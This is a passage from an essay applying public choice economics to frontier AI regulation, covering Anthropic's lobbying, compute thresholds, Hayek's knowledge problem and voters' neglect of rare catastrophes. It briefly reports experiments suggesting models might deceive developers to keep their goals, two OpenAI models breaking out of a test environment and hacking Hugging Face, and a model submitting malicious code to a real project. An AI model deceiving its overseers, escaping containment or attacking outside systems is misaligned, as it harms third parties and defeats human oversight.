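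In Yandle's story businesses quietly help the moral campaigners, but most of the announced election money in AI opposed them. In August 2025 Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections), announced that it had more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured light regulation. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Meta announced two more super PACs with tens of millions of dollars each. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports safeguards on AI. These opening sums favour the opponents of regulation by more than five to one. Anthropic's donation is closer to Yandle's story, though the company announced it publicly.

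### Sacks's accusation

Anthropic is therefore hard to classify. It is one of the leading developers and warns of catastrophe in much the same terms as the campaigners, so it could be both a Baptist and a bootlegger.

In October 2025 Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fear of AI, which he described as grown more than made. David Sacks, then the White House's chief AI adviser, accused him of hiding a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Albergotti (2025) reported in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, complained about an "AI safety industrial complex".

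The first replies were mostly about character. Albergotti thought that Clark and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, "aren't faking it". The investor Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and disclosed that his firm, Greylock, had invested in it. Neither reply answers Yandle, whose theory applies to honest people too. Amodei's reply, in a statement that October, was more relevant. He pointed to the $500 million exemption in SB 53 and said that Anthropic had proposed an early version of it to protect start-ups.

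The size of Anthropic's rivals also weakens Sacks's theory. Strict rules might drive out a start-up, but Google and Meta have more money than Anthropic and could hire all the compliance staff they needed. Anthropic could gain something if start-ups disappeared, but it would share that gain with the companies that threaten it most.

Albergotti also reported a different criticism from Liron Shapira, a safety advocate. Shapira accepted that Anthropic's employees were worried about AI, but argued that the company benefits from presenting safety as a problem it is working on, because this makes building the technology seem acceptable. Amodei has since written that many recruits chose Anthropic for its responsible practices. A reputation for caution can attract staff and customers even if Congress never passes a law, so the warnings may be profitable without being part of a plan to capture a regulator.

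### Mandatory testing and the argument with Baker

The accusation became more plausible in June 2026, when Anthropic asked for regulation much stricter than disclosure requirements. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed that qualified third parties test every model trained with more than a set amount of computation. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other dangers worse. The government could block models that posed unacceptable risks, a power he compared to the Federal Aviation Administration's power to ground unsafe aeroplanes. He promised substantial money to promote the plan, and said that the power to block models needed protection against political favouritism.

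On the day the essay appeared, Axios predicted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that Anthropic would face new accusations of wanting to lock in its dominance. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* then argued that Amodei's doomsday fears were convenient for crushing his competitors.

This position fits the theory best of any Anthropic had taken up to that point. Compulsory testing before release is the sort of control on entry that Stigler described, and many safety advocates wanted it too. The compute threshold would exempt most start-ups, but it could cover a young company with hardly any revenue and enough investment to train one very large model. An incumbent should fear that sort of rival. But such a company could also build a dangerous model, so a regulator who cared only about safety would cover it too, and the rule would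 look the same under either motive.

In August, the investor Gavin Baker said on the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts, that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). An Anthropic executive called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks noted that Amodei had not directly denied it himself, and repeated the charge of regulatory capture.

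Amodei did answer the charge about regulation in a post on X. He called the choice between concentrating AI through regulation and distributing it widely a false one, because the result depends on what the regulation requires. He said Anthropic tried "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller competitors. Both California bills exempted smaller developers, and Anthropic had objected that the threshold in SB 1047 was too low. It wanted more rigorous testing for the best models than for less capable ones. Amodei also thought AI tended to concentrate power with or without regulation, because the most capable systems need so much computing power.

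Anthropic's objection to SB 1047's threshold is good evidence against calling Amodei a bootlegger, because a bootlegger wants the law to cover its competitors and Anthropic wanted it to cover fewer of them. But the burden still falls on companies that have just outgrown the exemption, which are the challengers most likely to take customers from Anthropic. Tests could also be harder on developers who release open weights (model files that anyone can download and run). A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers but can't recall downloaded copies, so a cautious tester would demand more proof of safety before an open-weight release. Amodei said he wanted to leave room for open-weight models while addressing their particular risks, but that leaves unclear how much extra proof their developers would need.

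Sacks replied that a testing agency would be a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues, and that models would wait for approval while Chinese companies went ahead. Kahn countered that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. That shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but opening a restaurant costs very little compared with training a frontier model. There are also only five or six frontier developers, so losing one would matter far more than losing ten of San Francisco's restaurants.

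### An agreement to slow down

The proposals to slow AI development are the theory's best case. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if that became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In September Amodei went further and said that companies must slow down (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He wanted outside evaluators to work inside every frontier company, and Anthropic immediately committed to this. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and governments to seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states.

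Antitrust law is normally meant to prevent competitors from agreeing to hold back a product. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, had already warned that antitrust law might stop the companies from agreeing to a pause. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, suggested that Congress could create safe harbours for cooperation on safety, similar to the antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyberattacks. The antimonopoly writers Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, described the industry's call for an exemption as "a ruse".

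A simple example shows why both sides have a point. Two companies can each spend an extra $10 billion to improve their next model faster. If only one does, it takes $15 billion of business from the other and comes out $5 billion ahead. If both do, neither takes any business and each wastes $10 billion. But a company that holds back while the other spends loses $15 billion, so each spends the money regardless of what it expects the other to do.

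An enforceable agreement not to spend would save each company $10 billion and give safety researchers the extra time that campaigners want. Customers would wait longer for better models. The agreement would be both a cartel and a safety measure, and the companies would profit from it even if every executive signed it only to protect human survival.

Amodei had said in August that pacing should restrain the very best models without restraining those that are catching up. This would hurt the leader at first, but it could also keep the leader from being overtaken. Suppose the leader scores 100 on some measure of ability and gains 10 points a month, while a challenger scores 80 and gains 15. Without a limit, the challenger draws level after four months and then moves ahead. If a limit holds whoever is at the frontier to 5 points a month, the challenger catches up in two months, but the limit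 then applies to both companies. The leader loses its lead sooner but never falls behind. A leader worried about being overtaken might accept such a limit for purely commercial reasons.

Other companies' reactions fit the theory too. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's essay. In *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, Cheng (2026) called this a rare moment of agreement between the major labs. Karpf believed that Amodei was sincere, but argued that all his proposals benefited Anthropic and that he would revise them if they got in its way. The proposals would also keep companies, evaluators and officials in permanent discussion about what each company may develop, which resembles what Yandle had feared.

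The Baptists were not united. Some campaigners welcomed any slowdown, but that same month Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies warned the Senate against letting AI companies set the rules. Congress had passed no exemption by early December, so nobody could check whether its terms would favour the companies or the public.

### The leaked bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Safety advocates attacked the draft for being too weak, whereas if Anthropic were a bootlegger, it should have been strict in ways that hurt Anthropic's rivals.

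Anthropic's leaked draft bill would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court before blocking a model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the danger had to be foreseeable and imminent, and to involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The draft would override some state AI laws. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress, partly because evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

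The draft was also milder than Amodei's June essay, in which he wanted evaluation by either a government agency or private organisations that government authorised and inspected. The draft required evaluators to register with the Commerce Department but set no standards for them. An Anthropic spokesperson nevertheless said the bill represented the company's published framework and called its policies "sensible", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

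Environmental groups went along with the scrubber rule in 1977, but this time the campaigners rejected the bill after reading the text. Any coalition that had existed over SB 53 did not extend to this bill. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had sided with Anthropic over SB 53, said that the draft made him "viscerally angry" and would probably make it harder for a court to restrict a frontier model than it is under existing law.

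Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the company's draft bill in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino said that the damage thresholds came from California law, that the power to halt a model was substantial and needed a guard against abuse, and that some members of Congress would reject any bill that left the states entirely free. He agreed that parts of the draft could be better and promised to revise the wording on state laws. Mowshowitz, a writer who supports strong safety rules, thought the government should be able to take down a dangerous model first and argue in court afterwards, because some AI accidents would be irreversible.

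The draft mostly fits ordinary lobbying by a company that expects regulation and wants a version it can accept, the defensive motive that R Street mentioned. Its mild terms would have applied to every large developer, so it would have done little to raise rivals' costs. But Hashim and Mowshowitz offered another explanation. They suggested that Anthropic was afraid of the government, a fear that public choice economists recommend. The Trump administration had temporarily restricted foreign access to one of Anthropic's models in June. A company with that experience has reason to want a judge between itself and the officials, even if it honestly believes that some models should be blocked.

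Amodei moved back towards stricter rules in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, place evaluators inside the companies, slow the pace at the frontier, and set speed limits to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement. He said that Anthropic had already begun working with such evaluators and had taken first steps towards the other principles. Voluntary steps are better evidence of sincerity than essays, because they burden the company even if no law follows. They are still weak evidence, because a company that expects a law anyway loses little by complying early, and it can show legislators its own way of complying before they decide what everyone else must do.

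## Can a regulator know enough to write good rules for frontier AI?

A regulator that no company or campaigner could sway would still have to know what to require. Doubts that it could know enough go back to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that many people each hold a small part of the knowledge that good decisions require, and that no central authority can gather it all. Economists now call this the knowledge problem.

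### What a planner cannot collect

Hayek argued against central planning of the economy on the grounds that nobody ever has all the facts about resources, production methods and people's preferences. A planner who had them all could work out the best use of the resources by logic. Besides scientific knowledge, Hayek wrote, an economy depends on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". For example, a shipper can make a living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty.

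Reports from the shipper wouldn't help a planner much. Statistics lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may determine what someone should do with each one. The facts also change daily. Some of the knowledge is what later writers called tacit, meaning that people use it but can't fully put it into words. Hayek concluded that planners would have to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

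The man on the spot also needs to know what is happening elsewhere, and he learns this from prices. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, so manufacturers use less tin or switch to substitutes, which then become more expensive too. Hardly any of these manufacturers need to know about the mine, because the price condenses what matters to them into a single number.

Hayek conceded that well-chosen experts may command scientific knowledge better than anyone else, though someone still has to choose them. Whether an AI model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus is mostly a scientific question, which a team of biologists can investigate. But how a particular hospital or shop could usefully apply the same model depends on local circumstances that change over time.

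Hayek's argument therefore applies most directly to rules about how people use AI. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025) gives the example of a Texas bill, HB 1709, which would have made many businesses write an impact assessment for any AI system that could materially affect someone's access to a job, a loan or medical care. An employer might have needed one just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm determines who sees the advertisement. Knowledge of how to build frontier models is much less scattered. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American firms that build them, so an official could visit them all in a month.

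### Hidden, unknown and out of date

Critics who say that regulators don't know enough about AI may mean any of three things, and each has a different remedy.

| Claim | Example | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Companies know facts that officials don't | How a model did on its developer's private safety tests | Expert staff and duties to disclose |
| Nobody knows the facts | Whether a model would deceive its developer in a situation nobody has tried | Research and testing |
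| The facts change faster than the rules | How much computation it takes to train a dangerous model | Rules that are easy to update, or that don't depend on such facts |

Officials do currently know less than the companies. In August 2026 the European Union's AI Office gained the power to demand documents from frontier developers, evaluate their models and fine them up to 3% of global turnover. The unit responsible had 36 people, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that the risks of frontier AI are real but considers existing government institutions "poorly equipped to evaluate" them. Ball doubted in 2025 that Congress would pay for a better institution. He pointed out that the Commerce Department bureau enforcing export controls on AI chips has outdated computers and too little money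 to do its job properly, despite having supporters in both parties.

A legislature could close most of this knowledge gap if it wanted to. Ball acknowledged that the American and British AI safety institutes had hired capable experts, and a law can compel companies to hand over what they know. Until officials catch up, though, companies can use their greater knowledge to influence the rules.

Hiring more staff would not give officials facts that nobody has. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention early experiments suggesting that advanced models might deceive their developers to keep their original goals. Researchers disagree about whether these experiments predict how models will behave in ordinary use. A dangerous tendency would also probably emerge during training, when it is hardest to measure.

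### The 10²⁶ line

Compute thresholds are the clearest case of facts changing faster than rules. A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies to a model or its developer. President Biden's executive order on AI set the first well-known threshold in October 2023, at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a level no model on the market had yet reached.

| Rule | Threshold | What follows above it | How it can change |
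|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (2023) | 10²⁶ | The developer had to notify the government and share safety test results | President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ | Officials presume that the model poses systemic risk unless the developer shows that it is less capable than the leading models | The European Commission can move the line |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ | Safety duties, with the strictest only for developers with revenue of $500 million or more | The state must reassess the definition every year |

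New York and Illinois have since adopted California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado wrote that such definitions have "no strong technical basis". Nobody had found that models become dangerous at that threshold. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, most supporters of California's earlier bill, SB 1047, saw the number as a rough proxy for the generation of models after GPT-4.

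Training compute was a reasonable proxy at the time. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that it correlated strongly with a model's abilities and was fairly easy to measure. A compute threshold also exempted small developers automatically, because the largest training runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that regulators could roughly predict what a training run would produce and could track the scarce chips and energy it needed. Officials could therefore get from one number some of the help that Hayek's manufacturers get from the price of tin. But officials have to update a legal threshold themselves, while the price of tin adjusts whenever supply or demand changes.

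In September 2024 OpenAI released early versions of o1, a model it had trained to reason at length before answering. Such models do better with more time to think, so part of their ability comes from computation after training, which the thresholds don't count. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan think its training almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The research group Epoch AI thinks it probably fell below the EU's lower threshold too.

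Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains the effect with simplified figures. Training a large model might cost $200 million for the main run, in which the model learns from a huge body of text, and $2 million for refinement afterwards. With the new reasoning methods, a $20 million main run and the same $2 million of refinement would give equal performance. If computation fell in proportion to cost, an equally capable model that once took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train would take about 2.2 × 10²⁵, which is below the American threshold. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6, so reasoning methods may have only weakened the link between computation and ability.

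Outsiders also find it hard to tell which models have crossed a threshold. In 2025 Epoch AI identified 33 models that had probably used more than 10²⁵ operations and another 22 that might have. Where developers had published too little, its researchers estimated the computation from the model's test scores, which measure the ability that lawmakers had wanted computation to predict. When the researchers checked this method on models with known figures, it was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, and they couldn't use it for o1 at all.

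Even the developer may be unsure whether its model crosses the threshold. Suppose it uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations in a successful training run, 1.5 × 10²⁵ in a run that crashed, and 1 × 10²⁵ to generate training data with an older model. The total is 1.05 × 10²⁶, just over the American threshold, but leaving out either the crashed run or the generated data brings it back under. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several such questions and warn that two states with the same threshold might answer them differently. Companies would also have a reason to choose whichever counting method kept them exempt.

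A growing number of ordinary models will exceed the compute thresholds, even as small reasoning models stay below them. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030, with a range of 61 to 528 for 2030 if investment is much weaker or stronger than expected. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects between 103 and 306 models above the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Most of them will be far behind the frontier by then, and officials who have to read their paperwork will have less time for the most dangerous models.

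The obvious remedy is to change the threshold. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposed that the EU review its threshold regularly. That July, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that the Commission would soon brief member states on its plans, and that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although tens of models were about to cross the threshold. Ignorance doesn't explain the delay, because experts and national governments had both told the Commission that the threshold was out of date.

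The policy paper *Training Compute Thresholds* admits that computation is an imperfect proxy for risk but defends using it as an "initial filter", only to select models for closer scrutiny. This defence works well if the threshold catches too many models, since officials can examine the harmless ones and let them go, but it does little if the threshold misses a dangerous model, since officials then won't examine it.

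### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would make legal duties depend on the developer instead of the model. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Legislators can follow a company's spending more easily than its training methods, and the leading companies change more slowly than the leading models. American regulators already supervise banks largely this way, because a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky, but they approve medicines one at a time, since a pill doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

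A law of this kind could also cover dangers that no single model creates, such as a developer failing to protect a valuable algorithm from spies or running hundreds of small models together as a team. Officials wouldn't have to decide when an updated model counts as a new one, which is hard when developers adjust their models almost weekly. Instead, the company would report regularly on any dangerous abilities it had found in any of its models.

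One objection is that a company could divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that bank regulators and courts already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and that with so few frontier developers the trick would be obvious. They have no good answer if dangerous abilities spread to developers far behind the frontier. Ball expects costs to fall tenfold each year, so an ability that costs $1 billion to develop now would cost $100 million next year, and a company that spent only that much would be exempt. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the largest developers would still need supervision, which is true but leaves the smaller ones unsupervised.

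Like computation, spending is only a proxy for danger, though probably a more durable one. Officials who have chosen which companies to cover still have to work out what to require of them.

### The case for waiting

Ball also worries that lawmakers will act before anyone understands what they are regulating. On the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he said that "regulation invites path dependency", meaning that early choices limit later ones, even if the early ones turn out badly. His main example was open-source AI. It might stop a few companies from becoming far too powerful, or it might be a terrible idea, and Ball said he didn't know which. A strict law could seriously harm it before anyone found out which was true.

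Another of his examples was continual learning, the ability to acquire new skills after release. Developers might achieve it by letting a model take in far more text at once, which would require little change to the rules. But if they instead build models that constantly update themselves, a safety test done before release could be out of date within weeks.

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on whether lawmakers can correct a mistake. Suppose a good rule brings benefits worth 10 a year for ten years, a bad rule does equal harm, and lawmakers have a 70% chance of choosing the good one today. In a year, they will know which rule is good.

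- If they act now and can never change the rule, they can expect 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40.
- If they wait a year, they get nothing in the first year and 90 over the other nine.
- If they act now and can correct the rule after a year, they can expect 4 in the first year and 90 afterwards, a total of 94.

Acting early is therefore much worse than waiting if the rule is permanent and slightly better if it isn't. Rob Wiblin, who was interviewing Ball, pointed out that the sums also assume no catastrophe happens during the year of waiting. If governments wait until a danger is plain, they may have no time to set up the institutions to deal with it. Wiblin added that officials could learn from running an imperfect system, and that AI is unlikely to settle down soon enough to make waiting worthwhile.

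Ball supports some early action. Mathematicians have very good reason to think that quantum computers could break today's encryption, so he approves of the government's work on replacements before such computers exist. He also supported SB 53 after o1 convinced him that AI was advancing faster than he had thought, though he still predicted that the bill's compute threshold would "age really poorly".

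American AI rules have so far been fairly easy to change. Biden's executive order lasted less than fifteen months, and New York rewrote its definition of a frontier model in March 2026, before its law took effect. The EU has not changed its threshold, which is better evidence for Ball's fear.

### What prices leave out

Hayek's case against planners depends on prices giving the market better information than planners have. The price of tin reflects its cost to producers and its value to buyers. It doesn't reflect externalities, such as the smoke a smelter blows over the next village, unless somebody makes the smelter pay. Hayek accepted this in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), where he gave factory smoke as an example of harm that the price system doesn't deal with. The price of using an AI model likewise leaves out the danger to strangers.

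Markets can put a price on some future disasters through insurance premiums, or through the share price of a company that investors expect victims to sue. They can't do this for human extinction, because no victim would be left to sue, no insurer would pay, and nobody who had bet on the disaster could collect. Ball accepts that any sound system must make developers bear a meaningful part of the harm their models do to outsiders. But officials don't gain knowledge just because markets lack it, and both have little evidence about catastrophic risk.

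The developers don't fully understand their models either. In July 2026, as Stan reported, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. The UK AI Security Institute also found that an Anthropic model it was testing had submitted malicious code to a real software project. These incidents weaken the argument that officials should leave safety to the companies because the companies know best. They don't show that officials know better, since government experts were running the British test.

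### Rules that produce knowledge

Hayek's planner needs to have the relevant knowledge before giving any orders, but an official can also order people to gather it. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this is perhaps the main task of frontier AI regulation for now. They want the public and policymakers to understand the dangers before they appear, or at least as they do.

They therefore advise caution about laws that apply only once a model has shown some dangerous property. Such a law gives a company good reason not to check whether its model is deceptive, because finding out would bring strict supervision. A duty to disclose known dangers has a similar flaw. If two developers have equally dangerous models and only one runs tests, only that company will have bad news to publish. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that companies should also disclose which tests they ran and what precautions they took,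 which would let an official see that the other company had done nothing.

Officials won't learn much from disclosure if nobody has time to read the reports, which is a serious worry for a unit of 36 people. Companies may also hold back sensitive information if they fear a regulator will use it against them, which is one reason Ball prefers private overseers. Tests can miss dangers that nobody thought to look for. Even if the tests were perfect, officials would still have to decide how much risk to accept, which is a question of values.

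### Which rules need the most knowledge?

The knowledge problem is most serious for detailed technical mandates. A law written in 2023 might have required developers to test whether each model could help with cyberattacks, and given the model one minute to answer each question. That might have been enough for models then, but it would have understated the abilities of a model like o1, which improves with more time to think. The developer could have complied fully without finding the danger.

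Licensing requires somewhat less knowledge, because officials can let the developer decide how to build a model, but they still have to judge whether the model is too dangerous to release. A general pause on more capable models requires less technical knowledge than either, although officials would want strong evidence of danger before imposing something so expensive. Hayek's argument is therefore a better objection to detailed rules than to strict ones.

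Reporting duties and liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, suffer least from regulators' limited knowledge. Lawmakers can require a company to report what it has learned about its models without knowing in advance what it will find. In a liability case, a court examines an accident that has already happened, so lawmakers don't have to predict it. The developer, Hayek's "man on the spot", chooses the precautions and has a financial reason to choose well. But that reason disappears for a disaster that would leave nobody to sue, and a reporting duty alone would let a company disclose that its new model was dangerous and release it anyway.

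## Why might elections underprovide protection against rare catastrophes?

Even a regulator that knew exactly what to require would need powers and money from elected politicians. Public choice economists doubt that politicians will provide them, because voters give little credit for preventing a disaster that probably wouldn't have happened before the next election.

### Rational ignorance

In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), the economist Anthony Downs asked why a sensible person would study politics. Knowing which candidate is better helps her only if her vote decides the election. Suppose the better candidate's policies are worth $10,000 to her and her vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of being decisive. Voting correctly is then worth a tenth of a cent, which doesn't justify an evening of reading. Economists call her decision not to read rational ignorance.

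An informed vote can be worth much more to a voter who cares about other people. If the better candidate is worth $10,000 to each of 330 million Americans, the total gain is $3.3 trillion, and a 1 in 10 million chance of securing it is worth $330,000. Public choice theory allows for such a voter, but she has to know that a danger exists before she can look up what the candidates would do about it. She sees the price of petrol whenever she fills her car, but she can't see in her daily life how safe a virus laboratory or an AI company is.

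### A programme that nobody sees working

Suppose a country faces a 1% chance each year of a disaster that would cost $500 billion, and a programme costing $1 billion a year would halve that chance.

| | Without the programme | With the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | $5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Chance of no disaster in a four-year term | 96% | 98% |
| Chance of no disaster in a century | 37% | 61% |

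The programme saves $2.5 billion a year in expectation, so it is well worth funding. But the president who starts it will have spent $4 billion by the next election, and it will prevent a disaster in only about one term in fifty. Even then, voters will see an ordinary four years. There is also a 2% chance that the disaster happens despite the programme, and the president will then appear to have wasted the money. A rival who cancels the programme can spend the $4 billion on something popular and has a 96% chance of getting through the term without a disaster. Even a century of experience wouldn't settle who was right, since a country could easily avoid disaster without the programme or suffer one with it.

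Many of the people such a programme protects may also have no vote. Tabarrok argued in *AI regulation is unsafe* that most of the harm from an existential catastrophe would fall outside any one country's borders and after its current leaders have left office, so we should expect governments to ignore it. He cited national debts and fossil fuel subsidies as evidence that governments already neglect future people. His point about elections depends on when the danger arrives, though. Someone who expects catastrophically dangerous AI within three or four years can't also argue that politicians will ignore it because the next election comes first.

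### What American voters rewarded

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether voters reward prevention. They collected county results for American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, along with records of natural disasters and federal spending. They divided the spending into relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood defences. They compared each county with itself at other elections, allowing for national swings, to see whether the president's party did better when the government had spent more there in the previous three years.

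Relief spending won votes, but preparedness spending had no detectable effect on them. Increasing relief from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points in a county, and Healy and Malhotra estimated that one extra vote cost about $27,000. At that rate, a president who spent the imaginary programme's $4 billion on relief instead would gain nearly 150,000 votes, though the real number would be lower because each extra dollar of relief wins fewer votes than the last.

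Federal spending followed the votes. From 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, although preparedness was very good value. Healy and Malhotra calculated its value in three steps:

1. A 1% increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles cost about $6.7 million.
2. It reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%, or $49.4 million, which is roughly $7 for each dollar spent.
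3. Flood defences last longer than one cycle. After allowing for interest and wear, the total saving was about $15 per dollar.

The margin of error around the $7 runs from less than $2 to about $13, but even the low end is more than a dollar saved for each dollar spent. Healy and Malhotra also warned that an additional dollar would probably save less than the average one, because governments tend to do the most urgent projects first.

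The study gives less support to the usual explanation, that elections come too soon. Relief in the year before an election won about as many votes as relief spread over three years. Preparedness projects that a president started and finished within one term won no more votes than longer ones, and large projects won no more than small ones. Relief won votes when the government paid it directly to individuals, but not when it paid for shared benefits such as clearing debris. Less than 1% of preparedness spending went to individuals, so voters may have been rewarding payments to themselves rather than rejecting prevention. If so, longer terms of office would not help much.

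Later research is more encouraging about voters. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises work by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who found that legislators underestimate public support for preparedness. WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021) describes a study by Bechtel and Mannino, who found that opposition came from a lack of information about the advantages of preparing, not from a lack of personal experience of disasters. Neither finding contradicts the election results, because people can support flood defences and still vote for a president who sent them relief money. But the findings suggest that politicians could win some votes by explaining prevention better.

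### The tragedy of the uncommons

Floods happen often enough for researchers to measure what prevention saves. *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (Wiener 2016) is about catastrophes too rare for such measurement. The title plays on the tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource such as a fishery. Fishermen see their catches shrink and can agree on limits before the fish are gone. A rare catastrophe may give no such warning, and a society that waits to learn from its first one may not survive it.

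Wiener named three causes of neglect. People judge a danger by how easily they can remember examples, and nobody remembers an event that has never happened. They also become numb to very large numbers of deaths, so a billion deaths do not seem a thousand times worse than a million. Finally, the threat of punishment deters too little when a catastrophe could destroy the courts and voters who would impose it. Wiener thought the inability to learn from experience of such catastrophes, rather than uncertainty, was the best reason for taking precautions early. That weakens Ball's case for waiting until lawmakers know more, at least where the missing knowledge would come only from the catastrophe.

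In a 2005 review of Richard Posner's book *Catastrophe*, Wiener acknowledged research by Paul Slovic and others showing that people sometimes exaggerate, rather than neglect, rare risks that they dread. Wiener also warned that measures against one catastrophe can cause another. For example, an attempt to deflect an asteroid might break it into several pieces that are more likely to hit the Earth.

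AI only partly fits Wiener's description. Nobody has experienced an AI catastrophe, but smaller incidents, such as OpenAI models breaking out of a test and hacking another company, give some warning. However, these incidents may not resemble a catastrophe closely enough for people to learn the right lesson from them.

### Failing their own cost-benefit tests

American agencies have a standard method for deciding how much to spend on saving lives. They estimate how much people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, and use that to calculate the value of preventing one death. The Department of Transportation put this value at $11.8 million for 2021, with a range starting at about $7 million. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley applied this method to disasters that would kill at least five billion people.

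Shulman and Thornley used the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risk of catastrophe over the next hundred years: 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war. These imply that an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. Shulman and Thornley proposed a package of measures costing less than $400 billion over ten years, mostly for pandemic defences, with up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. They assumed it would reduce the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by 0.1 percentage points.

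- A catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
- Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
- At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting by 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, which is still well above the cost.

The weak point is the assumption that the package would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend this figure as cautious and think 0.5 is more realistic, but they don't derive it from evidence about each measure. With their other cautious assumptions, the package stops being worthwhile if it reduces the risk by less than about 0.06 points. A sceptic who puts the total risk for the decade at 0.1% would have to believe that the package removes more than half of that risk to consider it worthwhile.

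Shulman and Thornley's case for the pandemic measures is stronger, because it doesn't depend on estimates of unprecedented events. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so reducing the annual chance of another pandemic on that scale by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, more than those measures would cost. The United States spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019 and, they say, not much more after the pandemic.

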